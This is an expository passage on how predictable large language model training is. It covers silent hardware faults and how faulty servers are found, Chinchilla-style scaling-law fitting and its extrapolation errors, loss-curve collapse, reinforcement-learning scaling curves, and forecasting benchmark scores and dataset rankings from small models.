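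In the next test, they let errors build up within a training step but restored the correct weights afterwards. Single values could be wildly wrong, but the error in the gradient as a whole was small. It reached 5.1% of the gradient's length on the worst server and never went above about 1% on ten of the 15 servers.

Finally, Ma and colleagues let the errors accumulate without correction. They trained a model with the same design as the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 for 2,500 steps on each server. The weights on the faulty servers drifted steadily away from those on the healthy ones, but the loss curves were almost identical. One server made no errors until step 450, and then its weights began to drift quickly too. Most of the models drifted at similar speeds, even though some servers made far more errors than others. They conclude that the errors only trigger the drift and that the shape of the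 loss determines its speed. This conclusion fits the experiments with one-bit changes.

Fine-tuning on the same servers gave a less reassuring result. A model fine-tuned on a healthy server got 90.8% of the questions right on CosmosQA, a reading test, and using a different seed changed 6.7% of its answers. On all but one of the faulty servers, the fault changed at most 6.2% of the answers, less than the different seed did. On the remaining server, the loss spiked near the end of training and the model got every question wrong. The loss also spiked on other servers, but earlier in training, and those models recovered.

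The pretraining result is somewhat reassuring because a faulty server did all the calculations in each run, whereas most servers in a large job would be healthy. But the runs were short, at 2,500 steps, and Ma and colleagues suggest that longer runs or larger models might have produced spikes. Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied intermittent faults in models with up to 1.3 billion weights. Some of the faults caused short spikes in pretraining. Others turned numbers into NaN ("not a number", the result of an invalid calculation), which then spread through the network.

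The effect of a fault also depends on where it occurs. In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) introduced errors at different points in two small language models. In the forward calculation, lasting damage came from errors in the queries and keys that determine attention. They protected this part by calculating it twice, and added checks that needed less computation elsewhere. Training then stayed close to its normal course but took 1.7% to 6.8% longer.

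### Finding the faulty server

One cheap way to check a matrix multiplication C = AB is to add up each row of C. If w is a column of ones, then

Cw = A(Bw)

and the right-hand side takes much less work than the multiplication itself. A mismatch reveals an error, but the check has to tolerate ordinary rounding, so it can miss small errors. When Ma and colleagues tried it, it frequently detected errors on only one of the faulty servers. They concluded that doing calculations twice may be the only reliable method.

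Running every computation twice would halve the speed of training, but spot checks need much less extra computation. Large jobs train many copies of the model on different data and combine their gradients. Ma and colleagues propose adding one spare copy, which repeats the work of a different copy at each step and compares the gradients. In a job with 64 copies, the spare would add about 1.6% to the hardware and check every copy once every 64 steps. It would soon find a server that was always wrong, but it could miss one that made a mistake once a week.

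ByteDance looks for faulty servers after a failure. Suppose one of 24 servers, numbered 0 to 23, is faulty. Engineers first divide them into six groups of four consecutive servers and repeat part of the training on each group. If the problem recurs in the group with servers 12 to 15, they regroup all the servers by the remainder when their numbers are divided by 6 and repeat the test. If the problem now recurs in the group with servers 1, 7, 13 and 19, the faulty server must be number 13, the only one in both groups. Wan and colleagues needed this procedure for just 1.23% of failures in their largest jobs. They developed it because Nvidia's diagnostic tool finds only 70% of the servers with silent faults.

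These comparisons work much better when the arithmetic is deterministic. If two healthy servers can differ in the last digits, engineers have to ignore small differences and may miss small errors as a result. Meta found it worthwhile to run deterministic training on single servers for this reason. In its 32,000-GPU job, numerical problems such as silent corruption caused 37 interruptions, all of which engineers traced to seven servers. In one case, 32 neighbouring weights out of two trillion had jumped by more than ten million. Some of these investigations took several days.

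### Faults and the sceptic's argument

Hardware faults make it impossible to be sure of a run's exact weights beforehand. Someone who could do all the arithmetic of training in her head would get the result of a perfect run, but the real one might contain a wrong multiplication at step 450. This has nothing to do with irreducibility. Even a full run beforehand wouldn't reveal the fault, because the next run will have different ones. The sceptic thinks researchers have to run the training to learn what a recipe does, and they learn nothing about the recipe from a fault.

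These effects on the loss are mostly small. Rare severe failures matter more for abilities, as the failed CosmosQA run shows, but developers can limit the damage without predicting the fault. They can detect a ruined model with a quick test and resume from an earlier checkpoint. Altenbernd and Wiesner also found that recalculating the latest step whenever a weight update looks suspicious can prevent most of the harm.

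The greater danger for research may be mistaking a fault for evidence about an idea. A NaN in the loss can come from bad data, a bug in the code or a faulty server. In one month of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, Wan and colleagues traced three of four such incidents to the infrastructure and one to the code. A researcher who gave up on a new method after a single run ended in NaN might have abandoned one that works.

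## Predicting the loss of a large run from small ones

Seeds and hardware faults usually change the final loss of a stable run very little, so a forecaster can get a long way with a formula for the typical run. The most widely used formula needs only the size of the model and the amount of training data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss on text the model has not trained on, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that researchers fit to the results of real runs. A/N^α is the part of the loss due to the model being too small, and B/D^β is the part due to too little training text. The exponents α and β set how fast these parts shrink. E is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty.

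Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known constants in 2022, in their work on the Chinchilla model: E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With these values, doubling the model size cuts the size term by 21%, and doubling the data cuts the data term by 18%.

Chinchilla has 70 billion weights and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The first row of the table gives its predicted loss under the original fit. The second row uses a correction by Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), who recovered the original data points and refitted the formula. The original fit was off, apparently because the fitting program had stopped too early.

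| Constants | E | A/N^α | B/D^β | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.817 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |

The two predictions are close, but the two sets of constants divide the loss very differently, so their predictions differ more at larger scale. For a model with a trillion weights trained on 20 trillion tokens, the predicted loss is 1.80 with the first set and 1.88 with the second.

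Most of the predicted loss is the constant E, so percentage errors make forecasts look better than they are. An error of 0.008 is only 0.4% of Chinchilla's loss, but by the first set of constants, lowering the loss by that much would take a 12% larger model and 12% more data, or about a quarter more compute.

### Fitting and extrapolating

*Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (Li and Maddison, 2026) describes the usual way to find the constants. Researchers train models of one design at different sizes and on different amounts of data, and record each final loss. A program then searches for the five constants that bring the logarithm of the predicted loss closest to the logarithm of the measured loss. It penalises large misses less heavily than squared error would, so that one bad run has less effect on the fit. To forecast a large run, researchers put its N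 and D into the fitted formula.

If the model and its data grow in a fixed relation, a simpler formula with compute C as its only input is enough:

L = E + A/C^a

This A is a new constant, and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents imply an a of about 0.15. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains how an error in the exponent causes a larger forecast error the further the curve is extrapolated. If a is wrong by 0.005, the forecast of the loss above E is off by about 1.2% at ten times the compute of the largest small run, and by 3.5% at a thousand times. Researchers must also estimate E from the same runs, and a slightly higher E with a slightly steeper curve can fit them almost as well. One check is to leave out the largest of the small runs, fit the curve to the rest, and see whether it predicts the ones left out.

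Poorly tuned runs can spoil the fit. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) fitted the formula to models with 4 to 34 million weights and tested it on one with 268 million. They tried random combinations of hyperparameters at each size and kept the best. With four combinations per size, the results followed no recognisable curve, and with 16 they were still too noisy to fit. A curve appeared with 64, but it extrapolated poorly. They got an accurate law only with 256. Letting the learning rate decay cut the squared error of the forecast by 98%, while different ways of counting the weights made little difference.

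Lourie and colleagues explain this by the share of combinations of settings that work well, which grew with model size. At 4 million weights, 7.9% of combinations came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, and at 134 million, 28.1% did. Wortsman and colleagues found that larger models are more sensitive to the learning rate, but both findings could be right because the studies measured different things. Wortsman and colleagues averaged how much the loss worsened over a fixed range of learning rates, including rates at which training diverged, while Lourie and colleagues counted good combinations of many settings, in smaller models whose data grew with their size. If both are right, a developer should search widely at small scale and still avoid high learning rates at large scale.

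A search over hundreds of combinations is practical because a model with 4 million weights trains in under an hour on one GPU. But Lourie and colleagues warn that small errors compound when researchers extrapolate such a law, and they trust small models more for answering qualitative questions than for predicting exact losses.

### The record of forecasts

The best-known forecast is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's loss, described in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI fitted a curve relating loss to compute, with a constant floor, to models trained by the same method with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. It made the forecast shortly after the large run began, without using any of that run's results. GPT-4's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code was very close to the curve. OpenAI showed the agreement in a graph and didn't publish the amounts of compute, so outsiders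 can't tell exactly how small the error was. They also can't tell how many other forecasts the company had made.

More recent research reports failures more openly. Li and Maddison fitted the formula to only the lower-compute runs in the data behind the Chinchilla constants. The formula had fit the complete data well, but its predictions became noticeably worse for runs with 50 times the compute of the largest run in the fit, and worse still for larger gaps. A formula can therefore fit every existing run and still predict the next one poorly.

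Their own formula predicts the loss from the number of weights, the batch size and the number of training steps. It has at most seven free constants, or eight with a correction for normalisation layers. In a series of models with up to 2 billion weights, it predicted losses at up to 1,000 times the compute of the runs used to fit it, and it was more accurate than the Chinchilla formula on the same held-out runs. It also predicted the effect of changing the batch size while keeping the model and the data the same, which the Chinchilla formula can't do.

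The tests used runs that had already finished. The researchers withheld the large runs from the fit, but they could still choose a form for their equation knowing what such curves look like. The models were also small. The most compute used in any run was about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations, roughly 1/35,000 of the compute used in the main training stage of K2-Horizon's largest model. OpenAI's forecast is better evidence about very large runs, and Li and Maddison's tests are better evidence about how often such formulas work.

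### When loss curves collapse

A scaling law predicts only the final loss of a run. In *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks*, Qiu, Xiao and colleagues (2025) found that the whole loss curve is predictable too. They measured progress as the fraction of training completed, subtracted the estimated floor E from the loss, and divided the result by its value at the end of the run. After this rescaling, the curves of models of different sizes lay almost exactly on top of each other, an effect called collapse.

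For a constant learning rate, the reason follows from the formula at the start of this section. Halfway through such a run, the model is in the same state as a model that has finished a run half as long, so its loss above E is

A/N^α + B/(xD)^β

The best way to spend a fixed amount of compute is to balance the two terms so that B/D^β is α/β times A/N^α. Writing r for α/β and dividing by the final value gives

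(1 + r/x^β) / (1 + r)

N and D have dropped out, so the curve is the same for every model size. With Hoffmann and colleagues' exponents, the gap between a model's loss and E should be about 12% larger halfway through training than at the end, for every model in the family.

This proof applies only to losses that follow the formula exactly, and only experiments can show whether real losses do. Qiu and colleagues observed this collapse in transformers with about 10 to 80 million weights that learned to predict small images or chess moves, and in simpler networks on an artificial task. The curves still collapsed when the researchers lowered the learning rate during training, as most developers do, although this bends the curves away from the formula. The researchers explain this with an approximate model of the noise in training.

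When the learning rate fell to zero, the collapse became even tighter. For as much as the last half of training, rescaled curves from models of different sizes differed by less than the curves of a single model trained with different seeds. The method divides each curve by that run's own final loss. A run whose loss is slightly high by chance near the end usually finishes slightly high too, so the division cancels most of the random variation. A forecast can't use this to beat the noise floor, because the final loss isn't known until the run ends.

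Collapse depends on good settings. It failed when the researchers used the same learning rate at every width, even at sizes where this hardly changed the final loss, and when they increased the data too fast as the models grew. A developer could therefore treat a failed collapse among small models as a warning that the settings will not carry over to a large one.

### Judging a run partway through

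Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling with Collapse*, tested the idea on language models with 300 million to 3.9 billion weights. They found that loss curves collapse if the runs have the same learning-rate schedule, the same number of training tokens per weight, and the same fraction of the run over which weight decay averages the updates.

To forecast a large run, a developer trains a small model with the same three controls and divides its loss curve by its final loss. She then starts the large run, stops it early, and looks for the final loss that, when she divides the partial curve by it, best matches the small model's curve. For example, if the small model's loss was 1.1 times its final loss 30% of the way through training, and the large model's loss is 2.42 at the same point, she would expect the large model to finish at 2.20. In practice she would match a stretch of the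 curve rather than a single point.

Bergsma and colleagues used this method to choose the weight decay. They could pick a nearly optimal value after 30% of training for a model with 1.7 billion weights, and after 10% for one with 3.3 billion. Picking whichever run was ahead at that point worked for the larger model but failed for the smaller one. They had fitted the shape of the curves on models with 111 million weights, which used about a thousandth of the compute of the 3.3-billion-weight model. Choosing between settings is easier than forecasting each final loss exactly, because an error common to all the runs doesn't change their order.

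The reference curve also helped reveal a bug. The training loss of a model with 1.8 billion weights did not visibly rise until 90% of the way through the run, even after smoothing. But it had begun to depart from the rescaled curve of a model with 500 million weights at about 60%, when the job restarted on a different allocation of hardware. The problem came from a numerical error in the loss code that occurred only when the batch was divided in certain ways. The developers fixed the error and restarted from a point before the problem began, and the loss then followed the reference curve closely.

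*K2-Horizon* gives a larger example, the four models whose rescaled losses followed nearly the same path over 22 trillion tokens. Rescaling guarantees only that the curves meet at their ends. The models also didn't satisfy all three of Bergsma and colleagues' conditions, because they trained on the same number of tokens despite their different sizes, so their tokens per active weight ranged from about 680 to 5,800. Collapse may therefore not require this ratio to match exactly, at least in models trained on so much data, although differences that are hard to see in a plot could still matter for a forecast.

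All these methods assume that the rest of the run will resemble what came before. In an example from the benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, an Anthropic model, forecasts the final loss of a tiny language model from the first 20% of its run. Its stated assumptions include that training will not diverge or restart and that the data mix will stay the same. Extending the curve by hand would require the same assumptions.

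### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs a different formula, because developers measure success by the share of problems a model solves, which can't exceed 100%. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, use an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the pass rate after compute C, and R₀ is the pass rate at the start. A is now the pass rate that the model approaches as compute grows without limit. M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. If B is 2, the model has made 80% of its gain when C is twice M and 94% when C is four times M.

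The researchers trained a model with 8 billion weights on mathematics problems and set aside 1,000 problems to measure the pass rate. They fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 100,000, and the run followed the extended curve closely. For a larger mixture-of-experts model, they fitted the curve to the first 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000, and it again predicted the run well. Across three repeats of one recipe, the estimated ceiling varied by about 0.02, so a difference of 0.01 between two recipes could be due to chance.

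These extrapolations cover factors of two and about three, far less than the factor of 10,000 for GPT-4, and they need data from a large part of the run. They succeed partly because a curve flattens near its ceiling, which leaves little room for error. The forecasts were more impressive when the curves of two recipes crossed. Small batches looked better early on, but larger batches had a higher ceiling and overtook them. Fitting the curves can show this in advance.

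The ceiling depends on the training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the last layer in FP32 raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, presumably by reducing the mismatch between the generating and training programs. Some other recipes became unstable after about 4,000 GPU-hours, and no curve fitted to their early progress would have predicted this. The forecasts are also for the pass rate on set-aside problems of the same kind as the training problems. With small batches, results on separate benchmarks stopped improving while this pass rate was still rising.

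*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) combines a formula for the pretraining loss with formulas for the reinforcement learning curve to forecast the result before reinforcement learning starts, from only the model's size and pretraining data. The researchers tested this method by leaving out every run of one size and predicting those runs from the others. The largest models had only 680 million weights. For models with 1 or 2 billion, the researchers advise expecting errors at least as large as those at 680 million.

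### Why the loss is predictable when the weights are not

Averaging the loss over many tokens explains why two runs of the same recipe end with similar losses, but it does not explain why the loss falls along such a simple curve as models grow.

Li and Maddison's formula suggests an answer. They replace the network with a simple bowl-shaped loss that has infinitely many independent directions, numbered by n from the steepest to the flattest. Direction n initially contributes an amount proportional to 1/n^p to the loss. A model with N weights can learn only the first N directions, so the loss from the others remains. For a large N, adding up 1/n^p over all of them gives approximately

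1 / ((p − 1) N^(p−1))

which is the size term A/N^α with α = p − 1. The data term arises in a similar way. Training removes the error in steep directions quickly and the error in flat ones slowly, so each further stretch of training works on directions that contribute less.

No single direction matters much in the sum, so two runs can have about the same total even if their errors in particular directions are entirely different. The noise from random batches affects the expected loss only through its average size, so a forecaster doesn't need to know which batches the computer will draw. Similarly, in Israeli and Goldenfeld's coarse-grained automata, a summary could follow a simple rule even though the details did not.

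These results are proven mathematically for the bowl-shaped loss. Applying them to a transformer assumes that its loss behaves the same way, and the evidence for this is that the formula predicts held-out runs well. The loss of a real network is not a single bowl, since a one-bit change at the start can send training into a different valley. Nobody has derived a language model's exponents from its design and training text, so researchers still have to measure them.

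Training at the edge of stability raises a further puzzle, because the weights swing back and forth across a steep valley instead of sliding smoothly down it. In later work, *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024), Cohen and colleagues describe the smoothed path through the middle of these swings. Suppose the weights are at a distance q from the middle, along the steepest direction, where the curvature is λ. To a good approximation, the gradient there is

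∇L + qλu + ½q²∇λ

where ∇L is the gradient in the middle, u is the steepest direction, and ∇λ shows how the curvature changes as the weights move. The swings go both ways, so the middle term averages to zero. The last term doesn't, because q² is always positive. The smoothed path therefore moves downhill on the loss and also towards lower curvature, by an amount that depends only on the average of q².

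This average can be found without following the swings. Since the curvature stays near the stability threshold, the average of q² must be just large enough to cancel training's tendency to raise the curvature. Farid's small transformer showed a sign of this balance. Its curvature was 5% to 14% above the threshold in several directions, but equal to the threshold along the steps that training took.

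In experiments, the smoothed path stayed close to the path of real networks over long stretches of training. But Cohen and colleagues derived it by informal reasoning, and for training that uses all the data at every step. Calculating the smoothed path also takes at least as much compute as training the network. The smoothed path explains how a jagged process can have a regular average, but forecasting the result without doing the run still requires a scaling law.

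Qiu and colleagues have a formula for random batches that takes less compute. The expected loss is approximately the loss that training without noise would reach, plus a term proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the gradient. With one fitted constant, they used runs with a constant learning rate to predict loss curves for several schedules, model sizes and training lengths. Their derivation contains a second correction that should have improved the predictions, but it made them worse in some networks, and they don't know why.

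### One recipe and one mix of data

The constants in a scaling law depend on the training recipe and the text. Near the end of the first phase of training, the loss of *K2-Horizon*'s largest model averaged 0.88. The K2 Team then changed the mix of data, and the loss averaged 1.10 over the first 100 steps of the second phase. By the end of that phase, after another 8 trillion tokens, it had fallen only to 0.98. The increase doesn't mean the model got worse, because losses on different text can't be compared. But extending the curve from the first phase would have predicted a loss well below 0.88.

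Both of those losses are also far below 1.69, the value of E, which is the lower limit on loss in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula. This doesn't refute the formula, which never applied to the K2 Team's text. That text includes a lot of code and about 10 trillion tokens written by other models, and some of it is probably much easier to predict than ordinary web pages. The two projects also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token.

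Changes in the recipe can be just as misleading. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from their scaling laws that developers with more compute should spend most of it on larger models and increase the data much more slowly. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that model size and data should grow at the same rate, which means about 20 tokens per weight. As Lourie and colleagues recount, later researchers traced the disagreement to details such as how long the learning rate warmed up, whether the weight count included the embeddings, and whether the settings were tuned separately at each size. In the meantime, developers trained several very large models on too little text.

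Forecasters can therefore predict the final loss of a large run without doing it, contrary to the sceptic's claim. Researchers have done so from runs that used as little as a ten-thousandth of the compute, and a hundred runs of that size would together use only 1% of the large run's compute. But the forecaster still needs these small experiments. If someone proposes a new optimiser or data source, the old constants may no longer hold, and she has to train models of several sizes again to find out.

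## Predicting abilities and rankings from small runs

A developer who correctly forecasts a large model's loss still doesn't know whether the model can repair software or answer chemistry questions. Forecasting the model's result on such a task, called its downstream score, requires a further step from the loss. Developers also have to choose between datasets and network designs, so they need to know whether the option that performs best in small models will also perform best in large ones.

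### From loss to a test score

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced how a multiple-choice score arises from the probabilities a model gives to text. The starting point is the probability p of the correct answer, out of everything the model could write next. Its negative logarithm is the loss on that answer, which tends to fall predictably with scale. The evaluation program then compares p with the probabilities of the other answers on offer:

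share of correct answer = p(correct) / Σ p(answer i)

The answer with the largest share counts as the model's choice, and the question scores 1 if that choice is correct and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a question has two possible answers. A small model gives the correct one a probability of 0.02 and the wrong one 0.01, so it gets the question right. A larger model gives them 0.08 and 0.10. The loss on the correct answer has fallen from 3.9 to 2.5, but the larger model gets the question wrong. Even a perfect forecast of the loss on the correct answer would not have predicted this, because the result also depends on the probability of the wrong answer.

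Schaeffer and colleagues measured the effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. For each question, they calculated the correlation between the result and training compute across a family. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the correct answer had a correlation with compute above 0.75 for about 90% of questions. When they instead used the correct answer's share of the probability assigned to the answer choices, only about 40% of questions had a correlation above 0.75. Scoring answers as right or wrong reduced the correlations further.

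Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Moving probability from one wrong answer to another changes the score only if one of them was competing with the correct answer, so these shifts don't cancel out. A forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong answer to each question. These probabilities tend to rise with the correct answer's probability, but they can differ by several orders of magnitude between questions where the correct answer is equally likely.

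When a model writes its own answer, the score also depends on how the program picks each token. With random sampling, a model can answer a question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. The evaluation software, or harness, also affects the score because it sets the prompt's wording and which forms of an answer count as correct. For this reason, the K2 Team ran its own and other developers' models through a single harness. Even so, *K2-Horizon* warns readers not to treat jumps in the flagship's scores between pretraining and the next stage as gains, because the team changed its evaluation method between the two.

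### The dispute over emergent abilities

In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent" abilities, which seemed to be absent from small models and then appeared suddenly in larger ones. If they were right, a forecaster with only small models would have no trend to extrapolate.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that a sharp jump can come from the metric. Suppose a test accepts only a fully correct ten-token answer, and the model has the same independent chance of getting each token right. If that chance is 80%, the model gets 11% of answers right. At 90% it gets 35% right, and at 98% it gets 82%. Per-token accuracy improves steadily, but the score stays low for a long time and then climbs quickly. The loss on the correct answer would show the earlier progress.

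This reply explained many of the jumps but not all. According to Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, about 8% of the tasks with the sharpest jumps in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, remained abrupt under smoother metrics. Even with a smoother metric, someone who needs ten correct tokens in a row still has to predict when the model will produce them.

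### How often downstream forecasts work

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often scores follow a simple curve. They re-examined models that Gadre and colleagues had trained at many sizes and tested on 46 tasks. In the best case, the score is close to

a·exp(cL) + b

where L is the loss on some held-out text and a, b and c are fitted constants. Only 18 of the tasks, or 39%, improved in this smooth way. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and then fell, jumped suddenly, varied too much to fit, or showed no trend.

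Some of these patterns depended on the researchers' own choices. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one training dataset gave better scores than another at the same loss when the researchers measured loss on web text, but worse scores when they measured it on computer code. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in Gadre and colleagues' results but followed a clean curve in another project, which offered more answer choices and differed in other details.

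The 39% figure describes how well a curve fits finished models, so it isn't a success rate for forecasts. Some of the irregular tasks may show a trend when tested on a wider range of models. BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in the second project because the project's models had similar losses, but it did show one across Gadre and colleagues' wider range. Gadre and colleagues also found clearer trends when they averaged dozens of tasks. Averaging helps developers who want a general measure of quality, but not those who want to know about a particular ability.

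A common way to make an actual forecast is to train a ladder of small models and fit two curves. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, describe a simple version of this method, which Bhagia and colleagues developed. The first curve is a scaling law that predicts the loss L from compute. The second turns that loss into a score:

score = a / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + b

This curve is S-shaped. It is flat near guessing, steep in the middle around L₀, and flat again near the best possible score.

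Errors in the predicted loss affect the predicted score most on the steep part of the curve. If the score rises by 60 points in total and k has a magnitude of 10, an error of 0.02 in the predicted loss changes the predicted score by up to 3 points. The same error has little effect on the flat parts. But if all the small models are on the flat part near chance, their scores give little indication of where the steep part will start.

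*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), by Lourie and colleagues, avoids the second curve by relying on a finding by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that models trained on the same data have about the same abilities whenever they have the same loss, even if their size and design differ. A researcher comparing two designs then doesn't need to forecast any ability, because the design that reaches a given loss with less compute also needs less compute to reach the abilities that go with it. Lourie and colleagues checked this for two transformer designs, and on several easy tests the scores of both fell on the same curve. The method fails if the researcher changes the training data, which is often the decision she most needs help with.

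### When the seed decides

Two models with the same loss can differ in a particular ability, even when they are trained on the same data. Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, varying only the seed within each size, and then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add the longer numbers and one that mostly couldn't.

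As the networks grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success. A researcher who trained one model at each size might therefore see a sudden jump, while another using different seeds might see a steady climb. In a similar counting task, Zhao and colleagues found seeds that produced both patterns. The split remained when they used the model's loss on the worst token of each answer, so it wasn't an artefact of scoring whole answers as right or wrong.

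They found a similar split in a language model with 0.5 billion weights. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random weights, then trained it on mixtures of news articles and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, using 80 seeds for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, nearly every model scored close to zero. With 10%, some still did, but others scored 25% or more, which is at least as good as guessing among four answers. With more than 20%, every model was near or above the guessing level. A model with 1.5 billion weights reached that level with every seed on the 10% mixture.

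The loss on the MMLU answers also split into two groups, but the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump. A sceptic could cite this as a case where an ability depends on something the average loss doesn't reveal. However, the models in the lower group failed mainly because they didn't answer in the required form, and Zhao and colleagues had retrained existing models instead of starting from scratch.

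Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, found similar randomness in models trained from scratch. They tested the Pythia models that van der Wal and colleagues had studied, ten of each size, on prompts with one correct next token. In one prompt, the numbers from 1 to 9 are followed by 1 to 8, and the model has to continue with 9. All ten models of each size learned to do this at 160 million and 410 million weights, but some smaller models never did. The ability appeared abruptly, at a different time for each seed, and on average earlier in larger models.

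To find what had changed, the researchers compared the first checkpoint that could do a task with the one before it. They copied the attention patterns of the 16 most important attention heads (the parts of a layer that each weight earlier tokens differently) into the earlier checkpoint, which could then do most of what the later one could. The earlier model had evidently learned nearly everything it needed except which tokens to attend to. This explains the jump but doesn't help forecast it, because the patterns came from a model that already had the ability.

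These models have consistent accuracy on ordinary benchmarks despite the random timing, because a benchmark with hundreds of questions draws on many small abilities and the randomness partly averages out. It doesn't average out when forecasting a single ability.

For an ability near its threshold, a forecaster needs to estimate both the chance that a run acquires it and how good a successful run will be. Estimating the chance takes many runs. If three of ten small models succeed, the usual 95% confidence interval for the true chance is about 7% to 65%. Larger models succeed more reliably, so this uncertainty should matter less for abilities that much smaller models already have than for abilities that are only just within reach. Those newly reachable abilities may be the main reason to build a larger model.

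### Choosing between datasets

Ranking datasets should be easier than forecasting exact scores, just as ranking settings is easier than forecasting exact losses. Magnusson and colleagues trained 1,050 models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion weights, with three seeds each. They planned to train every model on 100 tokens per weight, but at the smaller sizes the second and third seeds stopped early. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, they checked whether the dataset that produced better small models also produced better models at 1 billion weights, based on average scores across ten benchmarks.

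Ranking datasets using models with 150 million weights identified the better dataset in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. At a fixed number of tokens per weight, compute grows with the square of model size, so a model of this size needs about 2% of the compute of the largest. Magnusson and colleagues also tried eight ways of fitting curves to results from several model sizes and extrapolating them. For the same compute, none of these identified the better dataset more reliably than ranking the datasets at one small size.

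How accurately small models ranked datasets depended heavily on the benchmark. For ARC Easy, a set of simpler science questions, they could rank datasets with a hundred-thousandth of the compute. For BoolQ, only rankings from partly trained versions of the largest models were better than guessing. Rankings were more reliable when scores varied little between seeds and a lot between datasets. At 1 billion weights, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 points for some datasets, so this variation explains part of the difficulty.

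Predictions improved a lot when the researchers ranked small models by the probabilities they gave to answers. With 0.01% of the compute, the researchers could then predict more than 80% of the pairwise results on several benchmarks, including MMLU and two coding tests. On half of the ten main benchmarks, the best metrics for small models were raw probabilities with no penalty for probability on wrong answers. This fits Schaeffer and colleagues' diagnosis that the wrong answers make performance harder to predict.

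An 80% success rate may understate how useful the predictions are, because many of the mistakes probably involve nearly equal pairs, where choosing the wrong one makes little difference. But the largest models had only 1 billion weights, and a ranking that holds from 150 million to 1 billion may not hold at 30 billion.

Lourie and colleagues met this difficulty when they compared two transformer designs, one that normalises its internal values before each layer's main calculation and one that normalises them afterwards. Researchers had taken nearly three years to settle on one of them. Lourie and colleagues fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million weights and checked them at 134 million. Normalising first worked better throughout this range. At larger sizes, normalising afterwards would eventually do better if each design had its own lowest possible loss, but not if both had the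 same one. Small runs give very poor estimates of this loss, so they couldn't show which assumption was right. The team preferred normalising first, partly because the other design was much harder to tune. Other researchers had already made the same choice, and the team knew this when they started.

### A ranking that may reverse

The K2 Team had to choose a mixture of training data for models far larger than those in its experiments. It compared three mixtures that differed mainly in their shares of web text, mathematics and instruction data (example tasks with answers). The web-heavy mixture had 36.8% web text and 4.1% instruction data, and the instruction-heavy one had 23.0% and 13.1%. The table gives the average score on 13 benchmarks.

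| Mixture | Measured, 1.5 billion weights | Predicted, 3.6 billion | Predicted, 7 billion | Predicted, 31.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-heavy | 36.6 | 51.8 | 53.6 | 57.4 |
| Instruction-heavy | 40.5 | 49.6 | 51.3 | 55.1 |

At 1.5 billion weights, the instruction-heavy mixture was the best of the three and the web-heavy one was the worst. The K2 Team predicted the opposite order at all three larger sizes and chose the web-heavy mixture.

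To make the prediction, the team trained 33 small models on each mixture, with between 36 million and 1.5 billion weights. They fitted scaling laws to the models' losses on several kinds of text and extended these laws to runs of 20 trillion tokens. They then converted the predicted losses into benchmark scores with a second formula, which they had fitted to earlier experiments with other mixtures, on models with up to 7 billion weights.

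The reversal is plausible. Instruction data resembles the benchmarks, so it should help early, but the K2 Team expected its benefit to level off while larger models kept learning from varied web text. But the forecast is for a model about 20 times as large as the largest in the first fit and a run 340 times as long as the longest, which together require roughly 7,000 times the compute. The predicted gap at 31.2 billion weights is only 2.3 points, and an error of that size would not be surprising in such a large extrapolation.

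To confirm the reversal, someone would have to train a large model on the instruction-heavy mixture too. The K2 Team doesn't mention such a run in its account of the decision, and its final mixtures all derive from the web-heavy one, so its large models' performance can't show that the rejected mixture would have done worse. In *DataDecide*, extrapolations did no better than simple rankings, but the study couldn't have detected a reversal that happens only above 1 billion weights.

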